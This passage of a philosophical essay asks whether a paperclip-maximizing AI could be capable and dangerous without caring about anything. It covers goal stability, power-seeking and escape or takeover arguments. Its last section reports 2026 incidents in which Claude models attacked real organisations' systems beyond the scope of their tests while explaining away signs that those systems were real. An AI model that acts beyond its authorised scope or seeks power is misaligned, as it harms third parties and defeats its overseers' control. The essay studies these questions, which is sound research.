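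Taylor also makes an argument she considers weaker, that an agent's choices don't show where its beliefs stop and its values start. A woman deciding whether to insure her shed against fire would make the same decision if she doubled the odds she gave to a fire and halved the value she placed on every outcome in which there was one. This limits only what an observer can work out from her choices. A programmer who stores a machine's probabilities in one table and its utilities in another can tell them apart, and a forecast of dry weather will change only the probabilities.

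### Letting a rule decide

A defender of fixed goals can accept most of this and still say that the machine never has to settle what it cares about. De Blanc suggests that programmers could state the utility function for one model and have it translated into all the others before they switch the agent on. *Model-based Utility Functions* similarly proposes utility functions for agents that learn their own models of the world. With such a rule, the machine would automatically carry its goal into each new theory of physics. Taylor may be right that rationality doesn't select the rule, but it doesn't select the goal of making paperclips either, and Bostrom never claimed that it did. In a footnote, he allows that an agent might rewrite its goal to fit a new ontology, and cites de Blanc.

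Taylor's argument seems compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which requires only that such a mind be possible. She grants that things like paperclip maximizers seem possible. She questions whether a goal can be specified once, in the terms available at the time, and then left alone. Whoever writes the translation rule decides part of the machine's goal, possibly without realising it.

A fixed rule can also keep a machine going when a person would stop. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose they had built a machine to collect as much of it as possible, and the machine then discovered oxygen. De Blanc's method would still produce the best available match for phlogiston. If that were air with the oxygen removed, the machine would start pumping the oxygen out of rooms. A chemist who had spent her life collecting phlogiston could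 conclude that it doesn't exist and stop.

Programmers could set a limit on how bad the match can get, beyond which the machine would assign every outcome the same value and stop. Haugeland would presumably reply that the machine was following one more instruction, like the chess program that quits after ten illegal moves, whereas the chemist sees that her aim made no sense.

The concept of a paperclip is more likely to survive a change in scientific theory than the concept of phlogiston was. It survived the discovery that solid objects are mostly empty space, because the new physics still explained why wire bends and stays bent. For a paperclip maximizer, the crisis would probably be confined to borderline cases such as the fused clips. The third premise of the objection is therefore partly true, since a goal about the world depends on some understanding of the world and can fail when that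 understanding fails. But an ordinary goal can survive the loss of almost everything else a mind believed, so a mind can be ready to give up its physics without being ready to give up its goal.

### Fanatics

Some people keep one fixed goal and seem no less intelligent for it. In 1994 Paul Hill, an American anti-abortion activist, shot dead a doctor and the man escorting him outside a clinic in Florida. He had expressed no remorse by the time the state executed him in 2003. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* cites him as an example of someone driven to violence by sacred values. Hill planned the killing, and he would have noticed and turned round if he had driven to the wrong building, so by any ordinary standard he was thinking about the clinic, the road and the gun.

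If Haugeland denied this, he would have to say that many ordinary people in history could not think. The MIT Press Reader notes that for centuries most Europeans lived under the sway of the pope, who could excommunicate people for contradicting church doctrine. Many of them must have never asked whether salvation was worth seeking, yet they certainly had thoughts about ploughs and the weather. It makes more sense for Haugeland to say that such people think but lack authenticity, at least about their highest end. His view allows this, because he claimed only that the deeper kind of responsibility was necessary at least sometimes and in some people.

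But then he needs a reason not to treat the maximizer the same way. He could say that a fanatic can at least reconsider, since people do leave extremist movements, sometimes after decades. Suppose, though, that a fanatic takes a drug that permanently destroys his ability to doubt his cause and has no other effect. The next morning he misreads a map, sees that the river is on the wrong side of the road, and corrects himself. It is hard to believe that the drug has stopped him from thinking about roads. He is still prepared to reject the map and, if he is a physicist, his physics. He has lost only the readiness to give up his goal, and his thoughts about roads don't seem to have depended on that.

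In one way the maximizer is better placed than most fanatics to keep its goal. A fanatic's goal usually rests on beliefs that might be false, such as that God commands it, and he may have to ignore evidence to protect them. His friends often share these beliefs and may reject him if he gives them up. The goal of making paperclips rests on little more than the belief that paperclips can exist. The machine would not have to ignore any fact to keep its goal, and it would have good reasons to be accurate about nearly everything.

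Haugeland could still say that the machine has not taken responsibility for what it values, and he thought the ability to do so belonged to "the deepest essence of humanity". Not having done so may be a serious failing, and Hill had it too, but it gives no reason to think that the machine's beliefs about wire are false, or that they are not about wire.

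## Whether a machine that cares about nothing could still be capable and dangerous

Even if Haugeland was right and a paperclip maximizer has no beliefs about wire and no genuine intelligence, its press would still run. Anyone worried that such a machine might take people apart for their atoms would want to know whether its lack of understanding would stop it, and knowing that it isn't intelligent doesn't settle that.

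### The argument without the word "intelligent"

Müller and Cannon reduce the usual argument for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk that humanity dies out, to two premises. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The substitution reply to Haugeland replaces "intelligent" with "able to achieve its objective across many domains":

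1. People may build a machine that is far better than they are at achieving its objective across many domains, and they could not control it.
2. A machine with this ability could have more or less any objective.
3. So people may lose control to a machine whose objective is harmful to them.

Someone who thinks that only caring beings are intelligent can accept both premises, since neither mentions understanding. The first may even require more ability than the argument needs. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI might overpower humanity if it were superior only in some strategically important domains. It could be very bad at philosophy and humour, as long as it was good enough at making money, finding software flaws and persuading people.

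An objective that sounds harmless could also be dangerous if power over people helped to achieve it. Tarsney examines when power helps, without assuming anything about whether the machine cares. He takes an expected-utility maximizer and represents our ignorance of its goals by drawing its utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another. Suppose one path leads only to outcome C, while a second lets the machine choose later between A and B. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so, leaving ties aside, it takes the second path two times out of three. If the second path kept nine outcomes open, the machine would take it nine times out of ten. If having power means, roughly, having more outcomes within reach, most possible goals favour gaining it.

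Tarsney also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options, so someone who doesn't know the machine's goal often can't use it to predict what the machine will do. It is more useful for predicting what a machine would do if it had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Developers also don't choose goals at random, and Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe. But learning that nothing mattered to the machine would not strengthen any of these doubts.

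### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon think both premises of the usual argument are true, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about losing control, it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to reflect on goals. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, their name for thin intelligence. An argument that changes the meaning of its main term is invalid. They argue that if "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the premise about goals loses its support, because a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and stop.

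The substitution reply uses the instrumental meaning of intelligence throughout, and they doubt that this can work either. The Go program AlphaZero endangers nobody, however well it plays, because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become a danger, a game program would have to step outside its "frame", the setting that determines what is relevant, and realise that it has an off switch. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

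Müller and Cannon argue that a machine that could do what the general does could also reflect on its own goal. Their example is an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. They find it arbitrary to hold, as is usual, that this program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but cannot think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

But the general in their example gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war. She never asks whether the war is worth winning, and a general can be brilliant at deciding which hill to defend without asking that question.

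### Häggström's answer

Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. But he argues that it would judge any alternative by its present goal, so it would usually refuse to switch, like the workshop machine when offered a new utility function.

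A paperclip maximizer would give up its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it comes across unless the maximizer changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. In return, the more powerful AI offers to build and maintain a heap the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, containing 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer calculates that accepting will result in more paperclips, so it adopts the new goal.

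The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more by some deeper measure, and switch for that reason. Häggström replied that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximizer.

Häggström also distinguishes between AlphaGo+++ being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. The program can certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, but it may not conclude that it is. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström says the program would reject the claim that killing everyone has "negative utility" because, to the program, the phrase means winning fewer games of Go. This seems too quick, since a program that intelligent would know that people mean something else by the phrase. His later reply is better. He imagines the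 program agreeing that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and answering, "Yes, but so what".

Häggström admits that he would be wrong if three contested claims about morality were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that anyone who knows them must act on them. He also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

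Dung thinks that even these claims might not help. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism, which in its strong form holds that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without some motivation to do it. Dung imagines a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and is completely unmoved by it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she is making genuine moral judgements. In the same way, a machine could declare that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that its declaration was not a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

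The same reply works against Haugeland if understanding requires caring by definition. Under that definition, a machine that cared about nothing would not have understood the guard it persuaded to release it, but it would still have escaped.

### Whether caring helps the objection

Müller and Cannon don't explain why a machine that can step outside its frame should also be willing to revise its final goal. Caring could connect the two. Dreyfus held that only an involved being can find what is relevant, and Haugeland held that a being who gives a damn can refuse its orders and take responsibility for what it values. If both were right, a machine would have to care to step outside its frame, and caring would also let it question its goal. A machine that did not care would be stuck inside its frame, as harmless as AlphaZero.

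Cannon, one of the two philosophers, has also written about relevance. In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that the usual definitions of intelligence cover solving a problem but leave out defining it. A machine told to solve climate change might do so by getting rid of all the humans, which nobody wanted. He proposes making AI more like us, including giving it a body and embedding it in surroundings, so that the same things would be relevant to it. But the machine in this example lacks our sense of relevance and is still able to wipe us out. Cannon treats that lack as the source of the danger, whereas the combined argument needs it to keep the machine harmless.

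Both halves of the combined argument are weak in any case. AI systems' existing abilities on open-ended tasks count against Dreyfus's half. Haugeland's half is weak because a being that can question its goal may decide to keep it, and because caring doesn't necessarily make a being safer. The cartel's bookkeeper cares a great deal but is no less dangerous to the cartel's victims as a result.

The claim about caring could even damage Müller and Cannon's case. Suppose a machine can leave its frame without caring, but has to care before it can seriously doubt its final goal. AlphaGo+++ would then think about its off switch because the switch affects its chances of winning, but it would never act on the thought that other things are more important, because nothing is important to it. Haugeland would have given defenders of the usual argument a good reason for drawing the line that Müller and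 Cannon called arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon write that machines with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use them badly. They deny only that such a machine would be a general superintelligence.

### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a University of Toronto philosopher who drew heavily on Haugeland, had a demanding idea of intelligence but still expected machines without it to be powerful. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the skilled manipulation of representations by a system that does not understand what they are about and cannot hold them to account. He described judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise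 of AI*). A system with judgment must be able to tell appearance from reality, and the difference must matter to it. Smith wrote that existing computer systems "don't give a damn" and that nothing matters to them.

*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) recounts Smith's example of a computer that has to copy a file to a USB stick. Just before it starts, a trickster swaps the stick for his own. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, and Smith objects that it cannot comprehend that anything has changed. It deals with whatever is in the drive and has no grasp of one particular stick that might no longer be there. A programmer could make it check the stick's serial number, but the trickster could forge the number. He could fool a person that way too, though once she found out, she would understand that she had been wrong about which stick it was.

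Smith thought machines could be powerful despite this limitation. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, he predicted that AI would produce "world-changing reckoning systems" but come nowhere near judgment. According to Mitchell, Smith was terrified that people would rely on reckoning in situations that require judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect less than judgment from each other.

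A hospital might use a reckoning system to decide which patients can go home. The system could predict relapses better than any doctor and still discharge a man based on another patient's blood tests, because it doesn't care whether the results are his. For this to happen, the system only needs to be good enough that the staff stop checking its decisions, and it doesn't have to seek power or have a strange goal.

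Mitchell also quotes Boden's remark that robots won't take over "because they couldn't care less". Boden and Smith agree that machines don't care, but Boden finds this reassuring. Her conclusion would follow if taking over required resentment or ambition. The machine in Tarsney's model has neither, and seeks power because it calculates that this is the better option.

Smith's standard for judgment is so high that people often fall short of it. A tired doctor who signs discharge forms without reading them is not exercising judgment, and a reckoning system might make fewer mistakes than she does. Smith did not give a clear way to tell which tasks require judgment, so a hospital would still have to compare how often doctors and reckoning systems make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are.

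His idea of judgment also combines two things, which is why Keer finds it hard to pin down. One is the ability to take objects as objects. The other is judgment in the ordinary sense, which someone lacks by "failing to uphold the highest principles of justice and humanity". The spy who reports scrupulously to her own service may have only the first. Giving a machine only the first would make the hospital safer, because the system would notice the wrong blood tests. It would not make a paperclip maximizer safer, because that machine would only make fewer mistakes about us.

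### What success at a task would show

Anyone who takes comfort in machines not caring must believe that caring affects what a machine can do. If a machine performs a task, then either the machine cares or the task doesn't require caring. If none of the abilities that would make a machine dangerous require caring, then a machine's lack of caring doesn't make us any safer.

Take someone who is 90% sure that running a large company requires caring and, independently, 90% sure that a certain machine does not care. She should think there is at least a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance that the machine will fail. Suppose it succeeds. Three possibilities remain:

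- Caring is required and the machine cares (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09).
- Caring is not required and the machine doesn't care (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09).
- Caring is not required but the machine cares anyway (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

If success was equally likely in each case, the chance that caring is not required has risen from 10% to 0.10/0.19, or about 53%, and so has the chance that the machine cares. If she had started 99% sure that the machine didn't care, she would now have to be about 92% sure that running a company doesn't require caring. The more confident we are that machines are indifferent, the more their successes count against the claim that performance depends on caring.

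Lemelin can avoid this result if caring need not affect what a machine produces, but then he has no reason to expect an uncaring machine to be less dangerous.

Someone could reply that caring is necessary only for tasks machines still do badly, such as deciding which research is worth pursuing. That weakness might protect us for a while, but how long would depend on whether a machine needed those abilities to do serious harm. Dung's point about strategically important domains suggests that it might not.

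Another possibility is that caring matters mainly for reliability. A machine without it might perform superbly for years, then fail badly the first time it misunderstood the situation, because it did not care whether its understanding was right. That limit on its performance would be little comfort, because people would have come to depend on the machine by then.

### Models that explained away the evidence

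Something like this happened in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them real access. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these actions affected real people and organisations.

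In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it thought this explanation had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now found that the models were reckless, carrying on with their tasks even when this could cause harm, and that their reasoning was biased, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

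The bias was clearest in Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies each piece of evidence on its own, the copies took 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. At one point it reasoned that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. It never tested this systematically. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs of reality, the model more often said that the target might be real, but it acted much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped its original plan.

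A defender of Haugeland could cite this case as a strong illustration. The chess player who finds a bishop on the wrong colour looks for her mistake because she won't tolerate the conflict. Mythos 5, by contrast, tended to treat signs of reality as proof that the simulation was good, so almost nothing it found could show that it was wrong. On five occasions, none involving a harmful step, it noted that its next move would work whether or not the internet was real. That is close to the indifference between appearance and reality that Smith described.

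A critic could answer that biased reasoning is usually a sign of wanting something. A gambler explains away his losses because he is desperate to win, and someone who didn't care would have no reason to deceive himself. On this reading, the model was too attached to its task. But the defender can reply that training may have favoured reasoning that lets a task continue, without anything mattering to the model. Anthropic looked for the origin of the bias in the model's training and found no single root cause, so the search doesn't lend much support to either interpretation.

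The differences between models are better evidence for the critic. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and later stopped by itself when it recognised the name of a real company. Stopping may have been luck, since it did so within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. But when researchers asked about its reasoning, it always admitted at least some bias, and in 28% of its answers it also changed its mind about where it was. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. If carelessness about the facts comes from a lack of caring that no machine can overcome, it is hard to see why it should vary so much between models.

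The incidents don't settle whether anything mattered to the models, but they show that a system can work skilfully for many hours while taking too little care to be right about where it is. They also make the line that Müller and Cannon draw look less arbitrary. The models stepped well outside the frame that the testers had in mind, yet Anthropic found that they pursued only the goal of the exercise they had been given. They kept to that goal even though moral objections were accessible to at least one of them.

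An ideal paperclip maximizer would not have made the research model's mistake, because attacking unrelated companies did not help that model complete its exercise. The maximizer would try to find out which systems were real because this would serve its goal. But knowing this would not necessarily protect anyone. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
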